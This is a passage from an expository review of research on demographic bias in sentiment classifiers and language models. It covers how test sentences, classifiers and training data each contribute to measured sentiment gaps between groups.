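Before 2018, researchers had looked for this kind of bias only in simple classifiers like Speer's. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested the 219 systems that 50 teams entered in a competition to rate emotion in tweets. Each system predicted either overall sentiment or the intensity of one emotion, from 0 to 1. To test for bias, the competition also required teams to run their systems on a second set of sentences, whose origin the teams didn't know.

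The table shows how many systems consistently scored the same sentences higher with African American names or with European American names.

| Predicted quantity | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive sentiment | 4 | 29 | 3 |

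Of the 219 systems, 186 had a significant racial difference and 167 had a significant gender difference. The gender results were more mixed. Of the 36 systems that predicted sentiment, 22 rated the sentences about women as more positive than those about men, and 9 did the reverse.

Most of the differences were small. In the 29 sentiment systems that favoured European American names, the sentence pairs that favoured those names differed by about 0.01 on average. The average gender differences were at most 0.03, although changing one word moved a score by as much as 0.34.

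Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not say what caused the differences because they knew too little about what each team had used. Their own baseline system learned one weight per word from the competition's labelled tweets and used no other resource. Its scores barely changed with the racial group of the names (by less than 0.002), probably because few of those names occur in the tweets. The larger racial differences in other systems therefore seem to have come mainly from what the teams added, such as pretrained vectors, word lists and extra tweets. The baseline's scores did change with gendered words, so the labelled tweets probably contributed to the gender differences.

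### "Old", "young" and a repair

Also in 2018, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues tested 15 popular sentiment tools for age bias in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. They took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers, such as "Old age is worth waiting for", and replaced "old" with "young".

The finding that "young" sentences were 66% more likely to get a positive score applies to tools that rely on word lists and that developers had validated on something other than social media. For tools trained on labelled text, another term in the analysis cancels the effect almost exactly (1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98). When the 15 tools were tested one at a time, only 4 were significantly more likely to label the "young" sentences positive.

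A word list is unlikely to include "Syrian", but it may well include "young" and "old", because these ordinary adjectives often express approval or disapproval. This may be why the lists did worse on age than the trained tools. A list with no racial or national bias can therefore still have an age bias.

Díaz and colleagues also looked for age bias in ten sets of GloVe vectors. They took 500 common adjectives and used arithmetic on the vectors to find an "older" and a "younger" version of each. Subtracting "young" from "stubborn" and adding "old" gave "obstinate", and doing the reverse gave "courageous". They put these adjectives into sentences and ran the 15 tools on them. Compared with a neutral substitute, the "older" adjectives were 0.91 times as likely to get a positive score, and the "younger" ones 1.09 times as likely.

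This second test is good evidence that the vectors associate youth with pleasant qualities, but poor evidence that the sentiment tools are biased, because "courageous" is a more positive word than "obstinate" and a good tool should score it higher.

In the last part of the study, Díaz and colleagues tried to locate the bias and remove it. One of the 15 tools, Sentiment140, was trained on over a million tweets, labelled automatically according to their emoticons. The researchers trained the same simple classifier on three versions of this data: all the tweets, only the 13,781 that mentioned "old" or "young", and all the tweets except those. They tested each resulting classifier on 169 pairs of sentences.

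| Training tweets | Average probability of positive, "young" | Average probability of positive, "old" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 |
| Only those about age | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 |
| All except those about age | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 |

Removing roughly 1% of the tweets eliminated about nine tenths of the gap. The classifier's design stayed the same, so this is clear evidence that labelled training examples can create a demographic gap in a classifier.

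The repair works so well partly because the classifier is simple. It treats each word separately and learned about words only from those tweets, so without any examples of "old" it has little basis for classing the word as negative. A classifier built on a pretrained language model would already have learned associations with "old" before training on any labelled tweets. Díaz and colleagues also warn that their method might not work for models that take word order into account.

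### The classifiers inside bias benchmarks

These findings matter for research on language models only if the classifiers used in that research are also biased. Demchak, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, tested four of them: VADER, a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the regard classifier, and Detoxify, which scores how toxic a text is.

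Each test sentence takes a statement that a dataset labels as a stereotype and attributes it to a group. For example, "The Finnish man was very energetic" became "Males usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic", with matching versions for "Females" and "Non-binaries". The table gives average scores for race and religion, where higher means more negative or more toxic. The race and religion scores come from different sets of sentences, so racial groups should be compared only with other racial groups, and religious groups only with other religious groups.

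| Group named | Detoxify | Regard | DistilBERT | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacks | 0.267 | 0.489 | 0.565 | 0.079 |
| Whites | 0.096 | 0.480 | 0.542 | 0.079 |
| Asians | 0.098 | 0.457 | 0.522 | 0.079 |
| Atheists | 0.118 | 0.673 | 0.539 | 0.090 |
| Jews | 0.179 | 0.528 | 0.558 | 0.090 |
| Muslims | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.568 | 0.090 |
| Christians | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.557 | 0.090 |

Detoxify's score for "Blacks" is almost three times its score for "Whites", and the regard classifier's score for "Atheists" is about 15 points above its score for any other religious group. DistilBERT's differences are smaller, at 3 to 4 points. But many of the gaps researchers have reported between groups are no larger than that, so a classifier like this could produce them on its own.

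VADER gave every racial and religious group the same score, as expected, because its word list doesn't include those terms. Its scores differed only for occupations, where "construction workers" scored 0.046 and the other four groups scored 0.049. This difference probably comes from the number of words rather than attitudes, because VADER's negative score is the proportion of a text that is negative, and "construction workers" adds one more neutral word than "nurses" does.

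The sentences are an odd test of sentiment towards a group, because they vary the group that holds the opinion, while the opinion itself may be about someone else. A classifier might reasonably give lower scores to sentences about people who believe stereotypes, but that would apply to every group equally. Demchak and colleagues also give no uncertainty ranges, so the smallest differences may be noise.

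### Which word is responsible?

Demchak and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among the words of a sentence. SHAP hides some of the words, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the score changes each time. The change depends on which words are already visible, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For a word *i* in a sentence with a set *N* of *n* words,

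$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *f*(*S*) is the score when only the words in *S* are visible. The fraction gives every order equal weight.

Suppose only two words matter, "Teachers" and "butcher". The negative score is 0.30 with both hidden, 0.40 with only "Teachers" visible, 0.50 with only "butcher" visible, and 0.70 with both visible. Revealing "Teachers" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.15. By the same method, the share of "butcher" is 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.40, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.70.

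When the sentence "He was a butcher for 30 years before retiring" was attributed to various groups, SHAP showed that "Teachers" raised the regard classifier's negative score considerably and "Bankers" hardly at all, so the classifier was reacting to the group's name. But Demchak and colleagues chose that sentence because its scores varied so much. Across all the sentences about occupations, the average score was 0.340 for teachers and 0.334 for bankers, so the classifier has almost no general bias against teachers.

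SHAP also cannot show whether the classifier learned a reaction in pretraining or from its labelled examples. A large share for "Teachers" would look the same in either case.

### Recent classifiers and prompted models

The problem persists, although the competition systems are now mostly of historical interest. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) tested 14 classifiers popular on Hugging Face and three small language models. They used language models instead of templates to write varied sentences about a group and then rewrite each one for other groups. A test case fails if the classifier's label changes between any two versions or its scores for them differ by more than 0.2.

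| Trait | Average failure rate of the 14 classifiers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 20.5% | 6.6% | 50.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 17.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| Religion | 17.0% | 4.3% | 47.7% |
| Nationality | 14.4% | 3.0% | 36.0% |
| Age | 11.0% | 2.3% | 23.2% |

The rates do not show that classifiers are more biased about disability than about age. The test used four disability groups and three age groups, and a case with more versions has more chances to fail. Some versions also differ in words other than the group. In one pair, a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones, and that difference alone could change the score.

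The classifier scored the film sentence very differently for France and Afghanistan, yet it had the lowest failure rate for nationality, at 3.0% of cases. One likely reason is that most of the generated sentences are openly positive or negative, so their other words push the score close to 0 or 1 and the nationality makes little difference. The film sentence expresses no sentiment, so its score depends on the country name. The test also covered only five nationalities, and Afghan was not among them.

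Language models used as classifiers have the same problem. Mistral-7B failed 17.1% of the nationality cases and 10.2% of the religion cases, and the two smaller models failed between 6% and 14% of each.

Prompted models in general often misclassify neutral sentences. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave five such models about 20,000 social media posts that people had labelled neutral. GPT-4-turbo, the most accurate, wrongly labelled 62.5% of the posts in one dataset and 71.6% in the other as positive or negative. The other four models were wrong between 75% and 92% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, and its explanation was that the writer was not looking forward to the school or work week.

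The errors correlated with certain kinds of words. For example, Gemma was more likely to wrongly label a post positive if it had more leisure words, and DeepSeek was more likely to wrongly label a post negative if it had more work words. The correlations, 0.74 and 0.77, overstate how strong the relationship is for individual posts, because Chen and colleagues grouped posts with similar proportions of such words and gave each post its group's error rate, which averages out most of the differences between posts.

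Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement about what "neutral" means. A RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the first dataset was wrong about 27% of the neutral posts in that dataset but 57% of those in the second, so learning how one dataset is labelled helps on that dataset. Chen and colleagues did not swap demographic terms, and all five models are now old. Their result matters here because many bias tests use neutral sentences, and a classifier that wrongly assigns sentiment to ordinary words could also assign it to the name of a group.

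### People in the text and people who write it

All the tests of classifiers so far concern people mentioned in a text. A classifier can also be less accurate on text written by members of a particular group, even if the text contains no demographic term. Counterfactual pairs can't detect this, because both versions have the same author or no real author. Kiritchenko and Mohammad explicitly excluded this kind of bias from their study.

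Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, tested emotion classifiers for gender bias on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel. The writers stated their gender and tagged each post with their mood, so the researchers did not have to rely on other people's guesses about either.

The researchers counted two kinds of error: giving a post the opposite sentiment to the writer's tag, and calling an emotional post neutral. The first kind was significantly more common on men's posts in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment in the planned analysis. When the posts were split into 16 individual moods, the same was true in 115 of 144 combinations, and the error rate was never significantly higher on women's posts. The researchers later tested nine language models, which also made more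 errors on men's posts.

Such errors can create a false difference between two samples of text. If a classifier misses a share *e* of women's emotional posts and *e* + Δ of men's, and both express the emotion equally often, women will appear to express it more often by a proportion

$$\hat{k}=\frac{1-e}{1-(e+\Delta)}-1$$

If a classifier has error rates of 40% for women and 45% for men, for example, the apparent difference is about 9%. Smirnov and colleagues found apparent differences above 10% in almost half of the combinations of classifier and mood, and as high as 50%. These figures compare a sample of only women with a sample of only men, so the distortion in mixed samples would be smaller.

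The people who label training data may be the source of the problem. In a separate dataset of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, human readers misidentified the emotion 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers. Alternatively, men may express emotions less clearly in writing, which would make those emotions harder for any reader to identify.

Classifier bias based on who wrote a text matters most when researchers analyse people's writing. It could also affect tests of language models if a model imitates a man's style or writes in a dialect that the classifier scores inaccurately. But it cannot explain the drop in score when "Afghanistan" replaces "France".

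### An unbiased score can still measure the wrong thing

VADER did best in the tests of racial and religious terms, but a tool for measuring bias in language models should also give scores that match what people think of the text. Sheng and colleagues tested VADER for this when they introduced regard.

The researchers gave the language models openings to complete. Some, such as "was known for", were about respect, and others, such as "worked as", were about jobs. The researchers selected 360 completions, half of which the sentiment classifier VADER had scored as positive and half as negative, and replaced the demographic group named in each with "XYZ". Three people then rated the sentiment of every text and its regard for XYZ. Dropping texts without a clear majority rating of positive, neutral or negative left 302.

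The table gives the correlations between ratings, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rank the texts in the same order.

| Comparison | Respect | Jobs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

VADER matched people's sentiment ratings fairly well but their regard ratings less well, especially in texts about jobs. Texts about respect tend to contain adjectives like "kind" or "lazy", which express both sentiment and regard. Texts about jobs are usually worded neutrally, but readers still think better of some jobs than of others. For comparison, the human raters' regard ratings correlated at 0.80 with each other.

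The true agreement is probably lower than 0.61. Sheng and colleagues left out texts that VADER had scored as neutral, and a sample of clearly positive and clearly negative texts usually gives a higher correlation than a typical sample.

A researcher who relies on VADER may miss real bias. When Sheng and colleagues scored GPT-2's text with both VADER and their new regard classifier, the regard classifier showed larger gaps between groups in negative scores. However, they trained it on only 212 texts, and it was right about 78% of the time on a test set of 30.

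### What human readers find

The main reply to the classifier explanation is that a classifier's bias cannot explain a gap that people also find when they read the same texts. How much this proves depends on what the readers could see.

The raters in Sheng and colleagues' experiment saw "XYZ" in place of the group's name, so their attitudes to the name could not influence their ratings. The ratings still differed between groups, and the gaps in negative ratings were wider for regard than for sentiment. This is good evidence that GPT-2 and the other model wrote differently about the groups. But there were only about 50 texts per group, and the results were not entirely consistent. For jobs, the texts about Black people got both more positive ratings and more negative ratings than the texts about White people. The sample was also chosen to have equal numbers of texts that VADER scored as positive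 and negative, so we can't tell from it how often the models wrote negatively about each group.

*Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024) extends the reply to ChatGPT and nationality. Expert readers and ChatGPT compared pairs of texts that ChatGPT had written about different nationalities. The texts seemed positive overall, but the experts and ChatGPT agreed that the texts reflected real-world biases. If the experts could see the nationalities, however, their own views may have influenced their judgments. Human readers can share a classifier's bias, as the readers who misjudged men's emotions did.

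A different reply uses human writing instead of human readers. *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (2023) scored GPT-2's stories about various nationalities and human-written news articles about or from the same countries. If the classifier takes a fixed amount *b* off any text that names a nationality, that amount cancels out when we subtract one score from the other:

$$(t_{\text{human}}+b)-(t_{\text{GPT-2}}+b)=t_{\text{human}}-t_{\text{GPT-2}}$$

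GPT-2's stories scored lower than the human articles by about 0.83 for the countries with the lowest scores, but by only about 0.11 for those with the highest. A constant bias in the classifier cannot produce that difference. The difference could still arise in other ways, for example if GPT-2 repeated the nationality more often than the journalists did. And if the researchers chose the lowest countries by their GPT-2 scores, some of the larger drop was inevitable, because a country can rank lowest partly by chance.

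## The case that the test sentences are the source

A sentiment gap can also come from the test sentences that researchers write. Writers of English often write "Black president" or "female CEO", but rarely "White president" or "male CEO". They just write "president" or "CEO" and expect readers to assume that the person is White or male. Linguists call this markedness. A group is marked if writers usually state it and unmarked if they usually leave it out.

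Templates put "White" in the same slot as "Black" or "Asian", which produces phrases such as "a White cartoonist" that are probably rare in the model's training data. If the model handles unfamiliar phrases badly, it may make more mistakes on the White sentences, and researchers will measure a bias that would not appear in ordinary text.

Some models seem to absorb markedness from their training data. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For photos of White faces in three collections, CLIP rated "a photo of a person" a better match than "a photo of a white person" 51%, 54% and 33% of the time. In two of the collections, the neutral caption was the better match significantly less often for other groups. White therefore seems to be CLIP's default race, though not a very strong one. The experiment did not involve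 sentiment.

### Sentences that say "White"

The main evidence on sentiment comes from Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues' *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026), the published version of their 2024 paper on unstated norms. They used three sets of templates to test six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

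| Template set | Where the templates come from | Example | Correct labels | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Czarnowska and colleagues | "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage" | One third each | 3,300 |
| NS-Prompts | Job descriptions from Wikipedia | "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" | All neutral | 48,840 |
| Regard | Sheng and colleagues | "___ was a pimp" | Mixed | 5,555 |

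They fine-tuned ten models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families on SST5, a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. (Their tables list an eleventh model, OPT-13B.) They merged SST5's five labels into negative, neutral and positive. They did five training runs of each model to see how much the results varied by chance.

The measure is the false positive rate gap. The correct label for the Amazon template "Everything I know about ___ culture I've learned from my mother" is "neutral". If a model labels the White version negative, the mistake adds half a percentage point to the White false positive rate, because the Amazon set has 200 positive or neutral sentences about White people. The table below uses real sentence counts and invented mistakes.

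| Group | Positive or neutral sentences | Wrongly labelled negative | Rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 36 | 18% | +7 |
| African American | 400 | 52 | 13% | +2 |
| Asian | 200 | 20 | 10% | −1 |
| Hispanic | 400 | 36 | 9% | −2 |
| American Indian | 600 | 48 | 8% | −3 |
| Pacific Islander | 400 | 32 | 8% | −3 |

The six rates average 11%, so the gap for White is +7 points.

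In all three template sets, African Americans have exactly twice as many sentences as White people, and American Indians have three times as many. The researchers probably used two or three terms for some groups but only one for White people. If so, the design has a weakness, because every result about the White group depends on the single word "White".

On the Amazon templates, most models wrongly labelled White sentences negative significantly more often than the average across groups. The larger OPT models, Llama-2 and Mistral also made this error more often for African American and Asian sentences, but the increase was smaller. Every model was significantly less likely than average to wrongly label White sentences positive. The Regard templates gave a similar pattern with smaller gaps, and in several models the gaps for White and African American sentences were highly correlated.

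On NS-Prompts, only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models clearly labelled White sentences negative too often. OPT, Llama-3 and Mistral wrongly labelled them negative at about the average rate. All the models wrongly labelled White sentences positive less often than average, which Kohankhaki and colleagues treat as part of the same pattern. However, every NS-Prompts sentence is neutral, so any positive or negative label is an error. OPT, Llama-3 and Mistral therefore made fewer errors than average on sentences about White workers. Their apparent bias against White workers may be a tendency to label sentences about other groups too positively.

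The size of the gaps varied a lot between models. Kohankhaki and colleagues calculated the difference between each model's highest and lowest group gaps, averaged over the three template sets. The table gives some of these differences in percentage points, and each model's accuracy on the Amazon sentences.

| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Span, wrongly negative | Span, wrongly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
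| Llama-2-13B | 64.7% | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 62.4% | 19.8 | 15.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 73.7% | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.2% | 2.0 | 8.9 |

White was the highest or lowest group in 58% of the spans for wrong negatives and all of the spans for wrong positives. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that newer models may be less affected by markedness, since Llama-3 and Mistral have the smallest spans for wrong negatives. But Mistral's span for wrong positives is about as large as Llama-2's, and a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for differences between groups. All these models are old and small by current standards.

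### Ruling out the film reviews

Fine-tuning could have caused the pattern. If "white" appeared mostly in hostile film reviews, for example, all the fine-tuned models could have learned to treat it as a negative word. To check, Kohankhaki and colleagues also classified the Amazon sentences by prompting, which involves no fine-tuning on reviews. They used six models with about 7 billion parameters: OPT, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen-2.5.

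They tried prompts with only a question, prompts with nine worked examples from SST5 or from a set of tweets, and, for every model except OPT, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 43% for one of the OPT prompts to 92% for one of the Qwen prompts. The results were noisier than with fine-tuning, but in most cases the models still labelled White and African American sentences negative more often than average. In most cases they also gave both groups fewer wrong positive labels.

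Fine-tuning on film reviews is probably not the cause, because the pattern appears without it. The agreement between the two methods does not narrow down the cause much further, because both used the same Amazon sentences and mostly the same pretrained models. The cause could be the sentences, the pretraining text or something in the models. The researchers did not repeat the prompting test for race with the other two template sets.

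### Does markedness explain the finding?

Many models give text marked "White" too many negative labels. Kohankhaki and colleagues conjecture that markedness causes this.

Kohankhaki and colleagues have some supporting evidence. Markedness should affect other default groups too, so they ran the prompting test on the Amazon templates for sexuality and gender. Sentences marked heterosexual or male also got more wrong negative labels and fewer wrong positive ones, although the results for "male" were less often significant. In the 2024 version, they also cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who studied text that language models wrote about ethnic groups. Text about Black people and text about White people had the lowest average sentiment, both before and after post-training. A DistilBERT classifier produced those scores, so it may have contributed to this result.

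But markedness alone does not explain why the mistakes are negative. Unfamiliar text should make a model less accurate, but there is no obvious reason it should also make the model more negative and less positive. On NS-Prompts, some models were more accurate on the White sentences. Phrases such as "a Pacific Islander cartoonist" must also be rare in training text, yet Kohankhaki and colleagues do not report a raised negative rate for Pacific Islanders.

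A rival explanation accounts for why the labels are negative. If writers usually leave "White" out, they may include it mainly when race is the subject, as in text about segregation, white supremacists or police shootings. A model trained on such text would learn to associate the word with conflict. The negative labels would then reflect a real association in the training data, and the test would have measured it correctly.

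Some Amazon templates fit this explanation well. The set labels "It was a splendid show of White heritage" as positive, but many people would associate the phrase with white nationalism, so a model's negative label may be more accurate. The sentence about the cartoonist has no such overtone, and on sentences of that kind the negative gap was near zero for OPT, Llama-3 and Mistral. RoBERTa and Llama-2 still had a gap there, so awkward templates about heritage and culture can't be the only source.

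Studies of training text offer the rival reading only weak support:

- The audit in *The Pile* ranked "white" below "Hispanic/Latino" and "Asian" but above "black".
- The audit by Elazar and colleagues singled out only "black" as more negative, not "white".
- *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* found that European American terms had the highest co-occurrence with both fear and joy, while anger and sadness occurred more with African American terms.

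None of these studies measured how often explicit mentions of "White" occur in text about racial conflict, so the rival explanation remains untested. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* also reports similar sentiment scores for White and Asian people, which shows that the word "White" does not always lower sentiment.

### What would settle it

Kohankhaki and colleagues say that confirming their conjecture would probably require training a language model from scratch on consistently marked text, in which writers state that someone is White as often as that someone is Black. They would then rerun the same templates. They left this experiment to future work because of the cost and the difficulty of building such a corpus.

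Even that experiment might not separate the two readings. Consistent marking would add "White" to millions of ordinary sentences about cartoonists and presidents. The word would become more familiar and also less associated with racial conflict, so both readings predict a smaller gap.

An easier test could use a default trait that has little to do with conflict, such as right-handedness. Writers rarely mention that someone is right-handed, so "a right-handed cartoonist" is unusual in much the same way as "a White cartoonist". If models label sentences about right-handed people negative more often than sentences about left-handed people, unusual wording is probably enough to cause the problem. If they don't, the rival explanation becomes more likely. "Heterosexual" is less useful because writers may use it mostly in arguments about sexuality.

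Both readings imply that sentences containing the word "White" are a poor guide to how a model treats most text about White people, which doesn't contain the word. They also imply that the score for "White" can distort the results for other groups. In the worked example, leaving out the White group lowers the average rate from 11% to 9.6%, which widens the gap for African American sentences from +2 to +3.4 points. A direct comparison of Black and White sentences would make the model look biased against White people.

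Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested sentiment systems with first names, which can signal a group without stating it, and found the opposite pattern. Most of the systems favoured European American names. Those systems are quite different from the models that Kohankhaki and colleagues tested, so the comparison is imperfect. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide which result to trust when tests conflict, as *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* points out.

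### Earlier criticism of test sentences

In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues examined four bias benchmarks: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and WinoGender. These test for stereotypes and how pronouns are interpreted, not sentiment. According to Kohankhaki and colleagues, Blodgett's team found poor definitions and logical failures in the test items, and suggested that markedness made some sentences unlike normal text. Blodgett's team did not measure how much any of these flaws changed the results.

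Small changes in wording can affect the measured bias. *Scaling Language Models* measured how strongly DeepMind's models associated occupations with men or women, using sentences such as "The ___ was a" followed by a gendered word. Changing "was" to "is" altered the trend across model sizes. The measured bias was also much lower when the researchers counted only the words "male" and "female" rather than a long list of gendered words.

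A term can also have a meaning the researcher did not intend. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) used activation patching to test whether models interpret "black" and "white" as races or colors in word-association prompts. Base models were equally likely to interpret the words either way, while models with safety training were 52.2% less likely to interpret them as races. The study is about implicit bias, and a full sentence about a White cartoonist is less ambiguous. Still, a test with very short prompts may partly measure sentiment toward colors.

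### Controls and their limits

Kohankhaki and colleagues propose comparing marked sentences with unmarked versions, such as "a White CEO" with "a CEO". *Scaling Language Models* had already included openings that mention no race or religion, such as "The person could", because writers often leave default groups unstated. Comparing the two versions shows how much each group term changes the score. But researchers first have to know which group is the default in the model's training text, which may differ between languages. Many sentences about "a CEO" also describe people who are not White, so the score for "a CEO" is not simply the score for White CEOs.

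Another proposal is to put a neutral placeholder such as "[RACE]" in the slot, which gives every group the same baseline and keeps the sentence's structure. LABDet similarly subtracts the score of a sentence with a blank. But "[RACE] cartoonist" is even stranger than "White cartoonist". If unfamiliar wording causes errors, the baseline will contain errors too, and the brackets may affect different models differently.

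Researchers can also avoid inserting group terms by taking group membership from metadata, from what people say about themselves, or from a classifier's guess. Kohankhaki and colleagues give two examples, a study of chest X-rays and one of hate speech detection. They report that these methods did not produce the same strange pattern, but this is weak evidence because those tasks are so different from sentiment classification. The method also loses the main advantage of counterfactual pairs, because texts by or about different people differ in content as well as group. If a classifier guesses the groups, its mistakes also affect the result.

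Researchers can use metadata about authors to show that a sentiment classifier misclassifies posts by men, as Smirnov and colleagues did, but not to test how the word "Afghanistan" affects the classifier's scores. Testing that requires sentences that mention the country. They could come from real text, like the Twitter contexts in CAMeL, but someone still has to check that each sentence makes equal sense with every name in the slot.

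## Whether the gap changes when only the training data changes

The most direct way to test whether training text causes a sentiment gap is to train the same model on different text and measure the gap again. If two models differ only in their training text, any difference between their gaps must come from the text or from chance. Corpus counts are weaker evidence because they cannot show which feature of the text affected the model.

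To isolate the text, researchers have to keep everything else the same:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the tokeniser
- the amount of training text and the training settings
- the prompts, the decoding settings and the classifier that scores the output

Researchers also need to know how much the result varies by chance. A random seed determines a model's starting values and the order of its training text. Models trained on the same text with different seeds will differ somewhat, so a difference between models trained on different corpora is weak evidence that the data caused it unless it is larger than the usual difference between seeds.

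Experiments that change only the training data are rare because pretraining is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, used only fine-tuning for this reason, though it acknowledges that pretraining models from scratch could have strengthened its claims.

### Nine models from three corpora

Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, came close to the ideal design. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three architectures (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) and three corpora. One corpus, HC4, is their own collection of medical text, mostly scientific papers. The other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, are general-purpose. Each model trained on 89 billion tokens.

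Each model then completed BOLD's openings on race and gender, such as "Jacob Zachar is an American actor whose". A DistilBERT classifier labelled the completions positive, neutral or negative. It also labelled the original Wikipedia sentences, which served as a baseline.

Of the Wikipedia sentences about men, 4.4% were negative, compared with 2.9% of those about women. Hispanic and Latino Americans had the highest share of negative sentences (12.6%), Asian Americans the highest share of positive ones (44.3%), and European Americans the highest share of neutral ones (60.4%). The table shows how the models' completions differed from this baseline.

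| Corpus | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| HC4 | No significant change | More neutral, especially for European Americans |
| SlimPajama | More positive for men in some models | More neutral for European Americans |
| FineWeb | More positive for men in some models | Generally more positive for all four groups |

The same three architectures were trained on each corpus, so these results suggest that the training text affects the tone of what a model writes. They are weaker evidence about the gaps between groups, because Maslenkova and colleagues compared the completions about each group with Wikipedia sentences about the same group, not with completions about other groups. If training on FineWeb makes a model more positive about every group by the same amount, the gaps stay the same. Scientific papers are mostly neutral in tone, so the HC4 models may have written more neutrally about people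 in general. That would narrow many gaps even if the papers were biased.

Most models' text about Hispanic and Latino Americans was less negative than Wikipedia's, whichever corpus they were trained on. This is probably because each prompt contains only the first few words of a Wikipedia sentence and leaves out whatever made the rest negative.

The comparison between corpora has two confounds. The first is that each corpus had its own tokeniser, built from about a billion tokens of that corpus. A tokeniser built from medical papers may split an actor's name into more pieces than one built from web pages, and Naous and Xu's work on Arabic place names suggests that such splitting can affect a model. Some of the difference between HC4 and FineWeb could therefore come from the tokenisers.

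Second, the same classifier scored the output of all nine models. This is a serious problem for comparing groups, because Demchak and colleagues found that a DistilBERT classifier gave some groups different scores in otherwise identical sentences. It matters less for comparing corpora, because a classifier that marks down Hispanic names will do so for every model. But the classifier could still distort that comparison if it tends to label technical prose neutral whatever the content.

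Maslenkova and colleagues also tested the models on medical prescriptions. This test shows how much the architecture can matter when the text stays the same, although it does not measure sentiment. They gave the models descriptions of patients in pain that ended in "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed", and compared the probabilities of nine opioids when the description included the patient's ethnicity and when it did not.

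The table gives the results for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native. Each figure is the number of opioids that became significantly more likely minus the number that became significantly less likely.

| Architecture | HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 |
| Llama-3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 |

For Mistral, changing the corpus reversed the direction of the bias. But Llama-3 made opioids more likely with all three corpora, while GPT-2 made them less likely, so for this group the architecture mattered at least as much as the text. The causes are unknown. Each figure comes from a single model with only 124 to 179 million parameters, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

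### One model and six online communities

In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a general language model, on posts and replies from each of six communities. The copies had the same tokeniser, architecture and pretraining but different fine-tuning text.

Four of the datasets came from Reddit: the stock-trading forum WallStreetBets, several cryptocurrency forums, posts mentioning COVID-19 from across the site, and NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to pandemic restrictions that Reddit later banned. The other two came from Ummah, a Muslim forum, and ChristianChat, a Christian one.

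Wald and Pfahler put words for 15 groups into six templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?", generated 13,300 replies from each model, and scored the replies from −1 to +1 with VADER. The communities differ a lot in overall tone, so Wald and Pfahler mainly compare groups within each model. The table gives three gaps calculated from their average scores. A positive number means the first group scored higher.

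| Model | Christian minus Muslim | White minus Black | Rich minus poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, before fine-tuning | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.420 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.038 | −0.013 | 0.086 |
| WallStreetBets | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| COVID | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.265 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.137 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Ummah | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.115 |
| ChristianChat | 0.236 | −0.001 | 0.129 |

The gap between Christians and Muslims is the most informative, because VADER gave both groups the same score in Demchak and colleagues' test. Fine-tuning on the Christian forum almost doubled this gap, and fine-tuning on the Muslim forum cut it to about a quarter of its original size. Little else differed between the models, so this is fairly good evidence that training text can change a sentiment gap. The size of each change is uncertain because there was only one model per community.

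A gap can also shrink without the replies becoming any kinder. The WallStreetBets model had almost no gap between Christians and Muslims, with slightly negative average scores for both, but nearly all its replies contained abusive language or were about banning someone from Reddit.

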